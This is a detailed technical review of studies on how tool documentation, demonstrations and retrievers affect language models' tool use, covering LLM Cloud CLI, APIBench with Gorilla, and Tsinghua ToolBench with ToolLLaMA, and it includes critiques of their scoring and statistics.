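Hsieh and colleagues' main test is LLM Cloud CLI, a benchmark of 200 commands for Google Cloud, which rents out computers and storage. CLI stands for command-line interface, where the user types commands instead of clicking. They renamed the commands so that models could not recall them from training. For example, `gcloud compute create NAME`, which creates a virtual machine, became `llmvm compute make NAME`. They made the same changes in Google's documentation and in real usage examples, which served as demonstrations.

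The benchmark has 50 questions, and each needs at least two commands. One question is how to deploy a machine-learning model from a local file. The answer is to copy the file to cloud storage with `llmutil cp`, then create a model version from it with `llmcloud ai-platform versions create`.

The documentation for all 200 commands was too long for one prompt, so Hsieh and colleagues retrieved ten documents for each question with TF-IDF, a simpler word-matching method related to BM25. They then cut the text to at most 600 words. The paper is unclear about whether this limit applied to each document or to all ten together. If it applied to all ten, the prompt included only a small part of the retrieved text.

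The score is the F1 of the model's commands, averaged over the questions:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the model's commands that are correct, and R is the share of the required commands that the model wrote. F1 differs from a success rate because a model that wrote one correct and one wrong command for every two-command question would score 0.5 on those questions without completing any of them.

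### Scores with and without documents

The table gives the average F1 for two OpenAI models. The figure after ± appears to be the spread between runs with different demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | text-davinci-002, no documents | text-davinci-002, documents | gpt-3.5-turbo, no documents | gpt-3.5-turbo, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.35 ± 0.02 | 0.18 ± 0.06 | 0.44 ± 0.02 |
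| 10 | 0.05 ± 0.02 | 0.35 ± 0.02 | 0.19 ± 0.06 | 0.44 ± 0.02 |
| 15 | 0.05 ± 0.05 | 0.35 ± 0.01 | 0.18 ± 0.06 | 0.42 ± 0.04 |

Documentation raised gpt-3.5-turbo's score from 0.13 to 0.45, while demonstrations alone raised it to 0.19 at most. The model scored 0.13 without either partly because it already knew ordinary Linux commands, such as `touch`.

Adding demonstrations to the documents slightly lowered the average score. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that extra examples can be redundant or teach the model misleading patterns, but differences of 0.01 to 0.03 mean little with only 50 questions. The paper also lists what seem to be the best individual runs, in which gpt-3.5-turbo scored 0.47 to 0.49 with both documents and demonstrations. Some sets of examples may therefore have helped, although picking the best run afterwards exaggerates the benefit.

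Hsieh and colleagues also varied the length of the documents by keeping only the first n words. Both models improved up to 600 words and then got worse, which they attribute to the difficulty language models had with long texts. They report no similar test for the number of documents. They also give no recall for the TF-IDF search and no oracle score, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors came from missing documents.

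### Why a few examples cover so little

Hsieh and colleagues attribute the weak results of demonstrations to their limited coverage. If each of 15 demonstrations shows two different commands, they cover at most 30 of the 200 commands. If all commands were equally common, those 30 would include both commands needed for a two-command question only about 2% of the time. An example also usually shows only a few of a command's flags (optional settings).

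In one case, the demonstrations often showed how to copy data but not the flag for choosing a port. The model guessed `-P`, which works in `scp`, a familiar Linux program for copying files. With the documentation, it correctly used `--port`. It also worked out that it had to create a topic before sending messages to it, a step the question did not mention.

However, the comparison gave documents an advantage, because Hsieh and colleagues searched for documents for each question but describe no such search for demonstrations. A larger pool of demonstrations and a retriever, as in SambaNova ToolBench, might have covered many more of the commands.

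The renaming was also fairly light. In the answers the paper prints, only the program names change and, in some commands, "create" becomes "make". A model that knew Google Cloud well could learn this pattern from a few demonstrations and apply it to other commands. The two models in the experiment gained little from demonstrations, but a current model might gain much more.

### Three smaller tool sets

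Hsieh and colleagues also tested gpt-3.5-turbo on three existing benchmarks with far fewer tools. ScienceQA has multiple-choice science questions, some with images. TabMWP has math problems based on data in tables. In NLVRv2, the model must decide whether a statement about two images is true. The table gives the zero-shot scores in percent.

| Benchmark | Tools | Without documents | With documents |
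|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 7 | 78.25 | 79.91 |
| TabMWP | 9 | 84.13 | 92.69 |
| NLVRv2 | 20 | 0.00 | 63.40 |

When the prompt contained tool documentation, the model did about as well with no demonstrations as with 16 on TabMWP or 12 on NLVRv2. On ScienceQA, it did slightly better with none than with ten. But ScienceQA is a weak test of tool documentation, since the model already scored 78.25 without it.

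The NLVRv2 result is weaker than it first seems. Demonstrations without documents scored 66.5 with four examples and 69.1 with 12, compared with 63.4 for documents alone. The documents, which Hsieh and colleagues wrote because the original system had none, also contained examples. The entry for a function that answers questions about images includes three sample calls, and another entry shows a correct and an incorrect way to combine results. The "zero-shot" prompt therefore still gave the model examples of how to write a call.

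On NLVRv2, with two randomly chosen examples and no documents, the average score was 43.1, with a standard deviation of 16.1 points. The standard deviation fell to 1.4 points with four examples and 0.1 with 12. A single 2-shot score could therefore make the same model look much better or worse depending on which two examples were used.

### What examples can add

Demonstrations can teach a model the order of calls, as with the Linear request. *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents* (Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty, 2025) describes a user who wants to reply to a colleague's last email. The demonstration shows the agent searching for the email and then passing its identifier to the reply function. Without such guidance, agents sometimes made up an identifier and tried to reply immediately.

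Examples also show the exact format of arguments. In τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, order numbers must start with "#". If the sign is missing, the software returns "Order not found", which doesn't reveal the mistake. Patel and colleagues had a language model write new documentation from five demonstrations per function, but the new documentation omitted this rule. OpenAI's o3-mini completed 10% of the tasks with the new documentation, 41% with the same text plus the calls from the demonstrations, and 79% with the original documentation, which states the rule.

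An example that differs from the task can also mislead a model. In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on 133 functions of Ivy, a Python library for machine learning. They gave each model the correct document with an example that didn't match the task, then removed the example. Four of the five models improved without it. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite rose from 69% to 80% and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 66% to 78%. The models often copied details from the example that didn't fit, such as the setting "VALID" where the task needed "SAME". In that case, adding four more examples, two with each setting, led Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to the right answer. The fifth model, which reasons at length before it answers, solved 113 tasks with the example and 111 without it.

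In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, removing examples greatly reduced scores. But each test task came from the example in the function's own document, so the model could find the answer in the prompt. Few real requests match an example so closely.

A retriever can help by finding examples that resemble the request. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) tests this on private code libraries. Adding the four most similar solved problems to the prompt improved the plain model's results on all 16 measures.

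### Better descriptions

The case for documentation depends on the documents being good, and many are not. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 MCP servers against a list of criteria. They found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions, and 56% did not clearly state the tool's purpose. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) tests the effect of deliberately introducing such defects. Defects in the description of what a tool does had the largest effect on which tool the model selected (11.6%), followed by inaccuracies (8.8%).

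Hasan and colleagues then had a language model fill in the missing parts of the descriptions. This raised the agents' task success by a median of 5.85 percentage points, though performance fell in about one in six cases. The agents also took 67% more steps, which can make them slower and more expensive to run.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, trained a model to rewrite tool descriptions. To illustrate the problem, they use a tool that looks up the year of a scientific work. An agent asked about Newton's law of gravitation searched for "Law of Universal Gravitation". When the description specified that the tool needs the full title, the agent searched for Newton's *Principia* by its Latin title and wrote a correct call.

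Guo and colleagues tested the rewriting with GPT-4.1 on StableToolBench, a later version of Tsinghua ToolBench. The success rate rose from 33.5% to 44.6% on multi-step requests, but only from 59.2% to 60.7% on single-step requests. On requests to a film database, it rose from 49.5% to 74.9%. In these tests, the program made the correct call after each step even if the agent had chosen a different one. This isolates the effect of the descriptions, but it also prevents the agent's mistakes from affecting later steps. In a separate test that used the agent's own calls, the benefit was largest when they added up to 150 or more tools to the list.

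The gains were smaller on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks the form of individual calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained up to 2.39 points and Gemini 3 Pro up to 1.43. Rewriting can also make results worse. On StableToolBench, GPT-4.1 scored lower with descriptions rewritten by EasyTool, a method with prompts designed for older models, than with the original descriptions. Developers may not need an elaborate procedure. In the production system studied in *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026), one rewrite by a language model achieved most of the possible improvement in choosing the right skill.

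### Whether the 2023 result still holds

None of these later studies repeated the LLM Cloud CLI experiment, so the evidence on newer models is indirect. It supports using documentation for unfamiliar tools, but not the broader claim that documentation makes demonstrations unnecessary.

Patel and colleagues compared the original documentation with five demonstrations per function and no documentation. The table gives success rates in percent on τ-bench and two benchmarks of office and customer-management software.

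| Benchmark | o3-mini, documents | o3-mini, demonstrations | GPT-4o, documents | GPT-4o, demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 78.6 | 48.5 | 86.3 | 54.6 |
| CRMArena | 72.1 | 69.2 | 84.5 | 66.3 |
| WorkBench | 24.2 | 41.5 | 17.3 | 17.8 |

Documents worked clearly better than demonstrations on τ-bench, but o3-mini did much better with demonstrations on WorkBench. Patel and colleagues caution that the benchmarks repeat the same kinds of tasks, so the demonstrations may closely resemble the test requests.

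Examples can matter more for a small model. In *Meta-Tool*, Kumar (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a home computer, with and without documents and five examples. Each benchmark had 50 tasks, and the scores are again success rates in percent.

| Task | Neither | Documents only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls (Gorilla) | 0 | 2 | 34 | 38 |
| Database queries (Spider 2.0) | 4 | 24 | 62 | 64 |
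| Web navigation (WebArena) | 0 | 26 | 28 | 32 |
| Linux commands (InterCode) | 10 | 50 | 44 | 54 |
| Average | 3.5 | 25.5 | 42.0 | 47.0 |

Kumar concludes that examples contribute 21.5 points and documents 5, but these figures measure what each adds when the other is already in the prompt. On their own, documents add 22 points and examples add 38.5, so the two give the model much of the same information. Documents alone beat examples alone by only three tasks on Linux commands, the closest match to LLM Cloud CLI.

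The function-calling test requires a strict format, and the model almost always failed it without examples. When Kumar replaced two of the five examples with malformed ones, the score fell from 38% to 14%. On Linux commands, the same change lowered the score only from 54% to 52%.

Hasan and colleagues found less need for examples in MCP descriptions. Removing the examples from their expanded descriptions did not cause a statistically significant drop in performance for any combination of model and subject area. The descriptions still explained the tool's purpose, parameters and limitations, so the model had other information about how to use it.

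## APIBench: one retrieved document decides the answer

Unlike SambaNova ToolBench and LLM Cloud CLI, APIBench has published results for more than one retriever. In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the same language models the same requests with no document, with a document from each of two retrievers in turn, and with the correct document. The scores below come from the revised version, published at NeurIPS in 2024.

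### Requests for machine-learning models

The tools in APIBench are machine-learning models for tasks such as recognizing speech or classifying images. Developers share these models on websites called model hubs, and one line of Python can load a model. Patil and colleagues treat each such line as an API. For example, `torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision:v0.10.0', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)` loads an image classifier from Torch Hub.

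APIBench includes 1,645 of these calls: 925 from Hugging Face, 626 from TensorFlow Hub and 94 from Torch Hub. Hugging Face hosted about 200,000 models at the time, many of them poorly documented, so APIBench took only the top 20 in each category. Each API document is the hub's description of a model, sorted into fields such as domain (the type of task), call, arguments, example code and measured performance.

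GPT-4 wrote ten requests for each API. The prompt included the API's documentation, three sample requests, and an instruction not to use API names or give hints. People wrote only 18 samples in total. One request is for a zoo that wants to detect the movement of different animals, and the reference answer is a general object detector. BM25 has few words to match here, because a word like "zoo" is unlikely to appear in the detector's document.

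Patil and colleagues set aside 10% of the Hugging Face requests and 20% of the others for testing, and fine-tuned a language model, Gorilla, on the rest. They split the data by request rather than by API, so a test request can call for an API that Gorilla saw in training with a different request.

The data also has defects. *Continual Model Routing in Evolving Model Hubs* (2026) uses only the Hugging Face part of APIBench, because the hubs name their models differently and the training and test sets contain different mixes of models. Even there, the model-name field was usually not in the format needed to find the model on the hub.

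### Scoring by syntax tree

Patil and colleagues compare code because running every answer would have required many software packages and often expensive hardware. Their scorer converts the call into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which represents the code's structure with the function at the top and its arguments below. It then searches the collection for an API with a matching tree. Only the function's name and the arguments that identify the tool have to match. In the example above, these are `torch.hub.load`, `pytorch/vision` and `densenet121`. The scorer ignores `pretrained=True` because it is optional.

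A call counts as an error if it matches an API in the collection but the wrong one for the request, and as a hallucination if it matches nothing in the collection. Correct answers, errors and hallucinations add up to 100%. For a request to turn speech into text, GPT-4 produced a hallucination by naming a real repository but a model that does not exist. By this definition, a call to a real Hugging Face model outside the 925 would also count as a hallucination. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that their Hugging Face list is incomplete. For that hub, they checked only whether the other language models gave the correct domain, while Gorilla had to pass the full test.

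*Gorilla: Large Language Model Connected with Massive APIs* tested its scorer against a human check of 100 of the model's answers. Both marked the same 78 answers correct. Only 72 of the programs ran successfully, because some had mistakes in the code around a correct call. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* later used syntax trees to score calls in several programming languages.

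The released scorer seems to accept some APIs other than the reference. An adapted version in CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.benchmarks.apibench* accepts any API in the collection with the same domain label as the reference, so one image classifier can stand in for another. The paper mentions more than 40 models that can classify an image, so a scorer that accepted only the reference API would reject most reasonable answers to an image classification request. A suitable tool can still fail because of its label, since TensorFlow Hub has separate labels for "image-classification", "image-classifier" and "image-classification-logits".

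### Changing only the retriever

The prompt contained the request, an instruction to use the documentation for reference, and one document. That document was the top result from either BM25 or a dense retriever or, in the oracle condition, the document for the reference API.

The 2023 version of the paper lists OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a text-generation model, as the dense retriever, while the revised version lists the embedding model text-embedding-ada-002. The scores are identical in both versions, so the later name is probably a correction.

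The table gives the accuracy in percent of three language models from early 2023.

| Hub | Language model | No document | BM25 | Embeddings | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | GPT-3.5 | 16.81 | 17.26 | 47.34 | 89.71 |
| Hugging Face | GPT-4 | 19.80 | 16.48 | 44.58 | 85.07 |
| Hugging Face | Claude | 6.19 | 14.60 | 41.37 | 77.21 |
| TensorFlow Hub | GPT-3.5 | 41.75 | 54.16 | 65.59 | 95.03 |
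| TensorFlow Hub | GPT-4 | 18.20 | 34.01 | 43.94 | 55.91 |
| TensorFlow Hub | Claude | 9.19 | 35.18 | 55.62 | 74.74 |
| Torch Hub | GPT-3.5 | 48.38 | 38.17 | 60.21 | 66.31 |
| Torch Hub | GPT-4 | 38.70 | 35.48 | 59.13 | 66.12 |
| Torch Hub | Claude | 18.81 | 39.78 | 60.21 | 63.44 |

(For GPT-3.5 with embeddings on Hugging Face, both versions of the paper print 29.08 in their main table. The 47.34 comes from a chart in the revised version and is almost certainly right, since only that figure makes the three outcomes add up to 100%.)

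On Hugging Face, replacing BM25 with embeddings raised GPT-4's score by 28 points, and replacing embeddings with the oracle raised it by another 40. The choice of language model mattered much less. The three models scored within 3 points of each other with BM25 and within 6 with embeddings.

On TensorFlow Hub, however, GPT-4 scored far below GPT-3.5 even with the correct document, and 38% of its answers were hallucinations. The revised paper adds a test with three demonstrations and no retriever, which raised GPT-4's score on this hub from 18.20 to 77.37, well above its score with the correct document. The demonstrations may have shown GPT-4 how to write the call in a form that the scorer recognized. The results of this test need some caution because, for GPT-3.5 on Torch Hub, the paper reports 73.11% accuracy and 72.58% hallucinations, which cannot both be right.

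### Why a wrong document costs so much

Because the prompt contains only one document, c in the identity S = c·a + (1 − c)·b is the share of requests for which that document was suitable. Patil and colleagues don't report this share, but we can estimate it from the Hugging Face scores. If a language model never succeeds with an unsuitable document, b is zero and S = c·a. Dividing the score with a retriever by the oracle score then gives c, as long as the requests for which the retriever found a suitable document were about as hard as the rest.

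For BM25, this gives 19.2% with GPT-3.5, 19.4% with GPT-4 and 18.9% with Claude. For embeddings, it gives 52.8%, 52.4% and 53.6%. All three models received the same documents, so the estimates for each retriever should agree if b is near zero, and they do to within 1.2 percentage points. "Suitable" here means any document that leads to an answer the scorer accepts, which may include other tools from the same domain.

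b seems to be low mainly because the models used whatever document they received. With several documents in the prompt, a model can ignore one and use another. Here it could use only the one document or what it had learned in training. GPT-4 answered about 20% of the Hugging Face requests correctly without a retrieved document, but it seems to have lost most of this accuracy when the prompt contained an unsuitable one.

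The types of failure support this explanation. When BM25 supplied a document, GPT-3.5's hallucinations on Hugging Face fell from 35.73% to 8.30%, but its errors, which are real calls to the wrong tool, rose from 47.46% to 74.44%. Its accuracy barely changed. This can be worse for a user, since an invented call usually produces an error message, while a real call to the wrong tool may run without warning. A low hallucination rate on APIBench is therefore weak evidence that a model is reliable.

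On TensorFlow Hub, the estimates of c for BM25 range from 47% to 61%, so b was probably not negligible for at least one model. GPT-3.5 scored 41.75 on this hub without a document, so it may have answered some requests correctly even when given an unsuitable one.

### When no document was better

BM25 lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on Torch Hub from 48.38 to 38.17, and GPT-4's by about 3 points on both Torch Hub and Hugging Face. Embeddings improved all nine results in the table but helped less when the request included a numerical condition.

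Patil and colleagues tested such conditions on the Torch Hub models with a published accuracy figure. For example, a user may want an image classifier that is at least 80% accurate on ImageNet, a standard set of test images. ResNeXt-101 32x16d qualifies at 84.2%, but MobileNetV2, at 71.88%, does not. The table gives the percentage of answers that met the condition.

| Language model | No document | BM25 | Embeddings | Oracle |
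|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 43.66 | 33.80 | 33.09 | 69.01 |
| GPT-4 | 43.66 | 29.57 | 29.57 | 59.15 |
| Claude | 17.25 | 29.57 | 31.69 | 69.71 |

Both retrievers made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 perform worse than having no document, and embeddings were no better than BM25 for either model. Neither method is designed to check numerical conditions, such as whether 84.2 is more than 80, so a document about MobileNetV2 can match "image classifier" and "ImageNet" very well and still describe the wrong tool. With only one document, the language model also can't compare candidates and choose one itself.

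### Retriever-aware training

Patil and colleagues proposed training the language model to handle wrong documents. They fine-tuned two versions of Gorilla from LLaMA-7B. One learned from requests paired with correct answers. The other's training data also included an API document after each request, a method they call retriever-aware training. They reason that because a retrieved document is sometimes wrong while the answer in the training data is always right, the model should learn to use relevant documents, ignore others, and rely instead on what it learned about the APIs in training.

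The table compares the two versions, again by accuracy in percent.

| Hub | Training | No document | BM25 | Embeddings | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Requests only | 71.68 | 11.28 | 28.10 | 45.58 |
| Hugging Face | Retriever-aware | 0 | 17.04 | 47.46 | 91.26 |
| TensorFlow Hub | Requests only | 83.79 | 34.30 | 52.40 | 82.91 |
| TensorFlow Hub | Retriever-aware | 0 | 41.89 | 64.96 | 94.16 |
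| Torch Hub | Requests only | 59.13 | 37.63 | 60.21 | 54.83 |
| Torch Hub | Retriever-aware | 0 | 40.32 | 61.82 | 67.20 |

The training clearly taught the model to use a correct document. With the oracle, it raised the Hugging Face score from 45.58 to 91.26 and cut hallucinations from 52.77% to 7.08%. The paper gives the accuracy gain as 23.46%, but its table shows 45.68 points. For the version trained on requests alone, even the correct document lowered the Hugging Face score by 26 points.

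The model shows little sign of having learned to ignore a wrong document. If it had, its score with a poor retriever should have stayed close to the 71.68 that the other version reached without a retrieved document. Instead it scored 17.04 with BM25, about the same as GPT-3.5, which had no such training. On Hugging Face, its score was 18.7% of its oracle score with BM25 and 52.0% with embeddings, nearly the same percentages as for the other language models. Without any document, it scored zero on all three hubs, and almost every answer was a hallucination.

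The choice of training documents probably explains this. Every training document came from the oracle, so the model never had to reject a wrong one and could answer every training request by copying the call from the document. A fairer test of the idea would be to train the model on a mixture of correct and incorrect documents.

Patil and colleagues report that on TensorFlow Hub, Gorilla's accuracy was 29.20 percentage points lower with embeddings than with the oracle, and 52.27 points lower with BM25. The losses were 43.80 and 74.22 points on Hugging Face, and 5.38 and 26.88 points on Torch Hub.

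The Gorilla paper still concludes that fine-tuning with retrieval is preferable. Its 2023 version adds that fine-tuning without documents may be better when no good retriever is available. It also warns that a poor retriever can mislead the model, which the revised version omits. The scores support the 2023 advice. On Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub, the model trained on requests alone did better with no document than the retriever-aware model did with either real retriever.

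Documents still have an advantage when APIs change, as Patil and colleagues illustrate with a request to remove the background from an image. Gorilla first suggested a model called `fcn_resnet50`. When they changed the model in the document to `fcn_resnet101`, Gorilla used the new name, and when they changed the repository, it used the new repository. In the revised paper, they add that Gorilla returned to `fcn_resnet50` when the document named a ResNet-60 version, which was not in its training data. This is the only direct evidence that Gorilla could reject a document, and they report no success rate for such changes.

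### ToolLLaMA on the same requests

As an independent check, Qin and colleagues tested ToolLLaMA on APIBench. They had fine-tuned this LLaMA-2 model on the web APIs of Tsinghua ToolBench, and it had no training on APIBench. They gave it documents from either the dense retriever they had trained for their own benchmark or the oracle, and scored its answers with APIBench's official method.

| Hub | Trained retriever | Oracle |
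|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 16.77 | 88.80 |
| TensorFlow Hub | 40.59 | 88.62 |
| Torch Hub | 51.16 | 85.88 |

ToolLLaMA did almost as well as Gorilla on Hugging Face when given the correct documents, even though the tools were new to it. When it had to use retrieved documents instead, its score fell by 72 points to 19% of what it had been, the same share that the other language models kept with BM25. ToolLLaMA's retriever had performed very well on web APIs, but on Hugging Face it seems to have been no better than simple word matching. A retriever's score on the collection it was trained for can therefore be a poor guide to how well it will work on another.

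Qin and colleagues also reran Gorilla, and one result differs greatly from the original. The retriever-aware version scored 93.01 instead of 67.20 on Torch Hub with the oracle. In the original results, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Gorilla all had error rates between 32% and 34% in this condition. It would be a strange coincidence for four different models to fail at such similar rates with the correct document in the prompt. In the new run, Gorilla made no such errors, and all its failures were hallucinations.

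This points to a problem in the original scoring or data. One possible cause appears in CAMEL-AI's adapted scorer, which only checks whether each required argument's text appears somewhere in the call. The name `fcn_resnet50` contains `resnet50`, the name of an ordinary image classifier. If `resnet50` came first in the collection, the scorer would match the call to that classifier and assign the wrong domain. The original Torch Hub scores probably understate how much the retriever matters, since Gorilla's gap between BM25 and the oracle was 27 points in the original results and 43 in the new run.

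## Tsinghua ToolBench: retrieved tools that scored as well as the correct ones

ToolLLaMA's score on APIBench's Hugging Face requests fell by 72 points when it used its own retriever instead of being given the correct documents. The same change did not lower its score on Tsinghua ToolBench, the benchmark for which Qin and colleagues built both the model and the retriever. There, it passed 66.7% of requests with the oracle tools and 67.3% with the retriever's top five. At face value, searching 16,464 APIs worked as well as receiving the right ones. Whether that is true depends on how ChatGPT wrote the requests, what the "oracle" contained, and what counted as a pass.

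### How ChatGPT wrote the requests

The APIs come from RapidAPI, an online marketplace where developers offer web services such as weather data and film databases. Qin and colleagues collected 10,853 tools, each a group of related APIs, with 53,190 APIs in total. They dropped APIs that did not work, responded slowly, or returned error messages or raw web pages. This left 3,451 tools with 16,464 APIs, an average of about five per tool. RapidAPI sorts its tools into 49 broad categories, such as finance, and more than 500 narrower collections.

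The researchers had ChatGPT write requests to fit the APIs instead of collecting requests from users. For each prompt, they sampled a few APIs and gave ChatGPT the documentation, along with three examples written by people. They told it to write ten requests and list the APIs relevant to each. Each request was supposed to be at least 30 words long, need two to five APIs without naming them, and include made-up values for the required parameters. In one sample request from the prompt, a user wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe and throw a party for it, and asks for cat facts, basketball news and a hotel in Houston. Someone seems unlikely to ask for all of this unless told to use those three tools.

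There are three types of request:

- I1 requests use several APIs of a single tool (87,413 requests).
- I2 requests use two to five tools from the same category, with at most three APIs sampled from each (84,815 requests).
- I3 requests work like I2, but the tools come from the same collection (25,251 requests).

The test requests also differ in how new their tools are to ToolLLaMA. "Inst." marks new requests for tools in ToolLLaMA's training data, "Tool" marks new tools from familiar categories, and "Cat." marks tools from new categories. This gives six test groups: I1-Inst., I1-Tool, I1-Cat., I2-Inst., I2-Cat. and I3-Inst.

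### The search for solution paths

ChatGPT also produced the training examples for ToolLLaMA by trying to carry out the requests. In ReAct, the usual method, the model writes a short thought before each call and follows a single chain of steps, so one bad early call can make the whole attempt fail.

Qin and colleagues instead used a depth-first search, which they call DFSDT. The model follows one path until it reaches an answer or gives up. If it gives up, the program returns to an earlier step, shows the model what it has already tried there, and prompts it to try something different. The search ends once a path reaches an answer. The researchers kept 126,486 successful paths and used them to train ToolLLaMA, which has 7 billion parameters.

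Depth-first search raised ChatGPT's pass rate from 40.2% to 64.8%. It uses more calls than ReAct, so in a separate test the researchers let ReAct start over until it had used as many. ReAct then passed 44.5% of requests, while depth-first search passed 63.8%.

### What counts as a pass

ChatGPT, acting as the judge, first decides whether a request is solvable, meaning that at least one of the tools provided might help. A request is unsolvable if all the tools are irrelevant or if it contains invalid information, such as a false email address. The verdict then depends on how the attempt ended:

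| How the attempt ended | Solvable request | Unsolvable request |
|---|---|---|
| The answer fully resolves the request | pass | pass |
| The model tried all the APIs, got nothing useful, and gave up or refused | pass | pass |
| The model gave up or refused early, or despite useful responses | fail | pass |

A made-up claim of success on an unsolvable request fails. ChatGPT judged each attempt at least four times, and the majority decided.

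The win rate is based on comparing two attempts at the same request, one of them usually by ChatGPT using ReAct. An attempt that passed beats one that failed. If both passed or both failed, the judge compares them on criteria such as how much information the answer contains, whether it is accurate, and how many potentially useful APIs the model tried.

Qin and colleagues found that the judge agreed with people on 87.1% of pass verdicts and 80.3% of comparisons. They checked 300 requests for each of four methods, which did not include ToolLLaMA with retrieved tools. The agreement is also weak evidence of how many requests the models solved, since a model can pass by giving up.

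### The trained retriever

The retriever is a small BERT network trained with ChatGPT's lists of relevant APIs as the correct answers. The table gives the NDCG@5 scores by type of request.

| Retriever | I1 | I2 | I3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 19.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 17.0 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 58.8 | 30.7 | 46.8 | 45.4 |
| Trained retriever | 89.7 | 77.9 | 87.1 | 84.9 |

All three did worst on I2, where the retriever has to find APIs from several tools at once.

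In *STUN-Bench*, Chakraborty, Trieu and Gupta (2026) found that the retriever's training and test requests had more in common than the way ChatGPT wrote them. All 765 test requests they examined appear word for word in the public pool of requests from which the retriever's training data comes. The released training code removes one list of test requests, but 314 of the 765 remain. The pool also contains other requests for every correct tool in I1-Tool and I1-Cat., the groups meant to test unseen tools.

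Chakraborty and colleagues then tested the released retriever on other tools, counting how often its top five results included at least one correct tool. The rate was 97.4% on 309 requests from ToolBench, compared with 68.9% for BM25. On a separate collection of 5,140 tools unrelated to ToolBench, it was 0.5%, compared with 13.6% for BM25. When they retrained the retriever without any requests for the supposedly unseen tools, it lost more than half its score on the I1-Tool group. Their retrained versions generally scored well below the released one, so the drop can't be used to correct the published 84.9. It does suggest that the retriever learned what requests for particular tools look like, which would also explain why it did so badly on APIBench.

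### Retrieved tools against the oracle

The table gives ToolLLaMA's pass rates with depth-first search. The last column gives the estimated 95% margin of error for the difference between two pass rates, p₁ and p₂, calculated as 1.96 times √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n], where n is the number of requests in the test group. *AnyTool* (Du, Wei and Zhang, 2024) reports the group sizes.

| Group | Requests | Oracle | Retrieved | Difference | Margin |
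|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1-Inst. | 200 | 57.0 | 64.0 | +7.0 | ±9.6 |
| I1-Tool | 200 | 61.0 | 64.0 | +3.0 | ±9.5 |
| I1-Cat. | 200 | 62.0 | 60.5 | −1.5 | ±9.5 |
| I2-Inst. | 200 | 77.0 | 81.5 | +4.5 | ±7.9 |
| I2-Cat. | 200 | 77.0 | 68.5 | −8.5 | ±8.7 |
| I3-Inst. | 100 | 66.0 | 65.0 | −1.0 | ±13.2 |
| Average | 1,100 | 66.7 | 67.3 | +0.6 | ±4.0 |

None of the differences exceeds its margin of error. The average gain of 0.6 points amounts to eight more passes in 1,100 requests. The data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 3.5 points to a gain of about 4.6, so they do not support the paper's claim that retrieved tools improved performance. They do make a large loss unlikely, at least by this measure.

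The drop on I2-Cat. may still be real. The margins treat the two runs as separate samples, but both used the same requests. A better test would use only the requests that passed in one run and failed in the other. Retrieved tools had 17 fewer passes on I2-Cat., which would be statistically significant if fewer than about 75 of the 200 requests differed between runs. If the two runs were unrelated, about 80 would differ. Qin and colleagues don't report the real number, but it was probably lower than that, since an easy request tends to pass with either set of tools.

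However, pass rates can vary this much without any change of tools. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) ran ChatGPT with depth-first search three times on I1-Inst., with the same tools each time, and got pass rates of 50.5%, 46.5% and 55.0%. This 8.5-point spread is as large as the biggest difference in the table.

The win rate is also inconclusive. It rose from 60.0% with the oracle to 63.1% with retrieved tools, but on I2-Cat., it rose from 58.0% to 60.8% even though the pass rate fell by 8.5 points.

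### Did the retriever find better tools?

Qin and colleagues say the retriever found substitutes for the tools labeled correct, some of which had better functions. Later work also suggests that other tools could often handle the requests. Chakraborty and colleagues had two people check the labeled tools for 50 test requests. In 23 cases, the labeled tool covered only part of the request or another tool was at least as good.

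An experiment by Du and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their agent, AnyTool, normally searches the whole catalog and tries again when it fails. It solved 58.9% of the I2-Inst. requests with the full catalog and 18.6% with a random selection of 1,000 APIs, which had only a 6% chance of including any particular API. If each request had needed even one specific API, the score should have dropped to about 4%. Other APIs must often have been good enough, unless the judge accepted answers that barely depended on the APIs.

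The evidence that the retriever picked *better* tools is much weaker. The retriever was trained to return the APIs on ChatGPT's list, not to find better ones. Its NDCG@5 against that same list was 84.9, so most of its top results must have been the listed APIs, and only a limited number could have been substitutes. The paper doesn't compare the pass rates of requests for which the retriever found the whole list with those for which it returned something else, which would be a direct test.

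AnyTool solved 58.2% of requests on average, while GPT-4 solved 38.9% with the oracle tools. This doesn't show that a search can beat the oracle, because AnyTool gets several attempts at each request. Without the extra attempts, it solved 19.6% of requests on I2-Inst., about half of the 38.3% that GPT-4 solved there with the oracle tools.

### An oracle with unneeded tools

Another explanation is that the "oracle" was not very good. Although Qin and colleagues call it the ground truth, it contained all the APIs that they had sampled to write the request, not just those that ChatGPT listed as relevant. For an I2 or I3 request, it could contain up to 15 APIs, though the request was supposed to need only two to five. In the paper's sample list for an I1 prompt, a single tool for generating test data has ten APIs, including one for random longitudes and one for random genders. The APIs that a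 request didn't need were there for the other requests in the same batch of ten.

The retriever, by contrast, learned from the shorter lists of relevant APIs and returned only five results, so it could give ToolLLaMA fewer irrelevant APIs than the oracle did. If it missed one relevant API but also left out eight irrelevant ones, the two effects might roughly cancel out.

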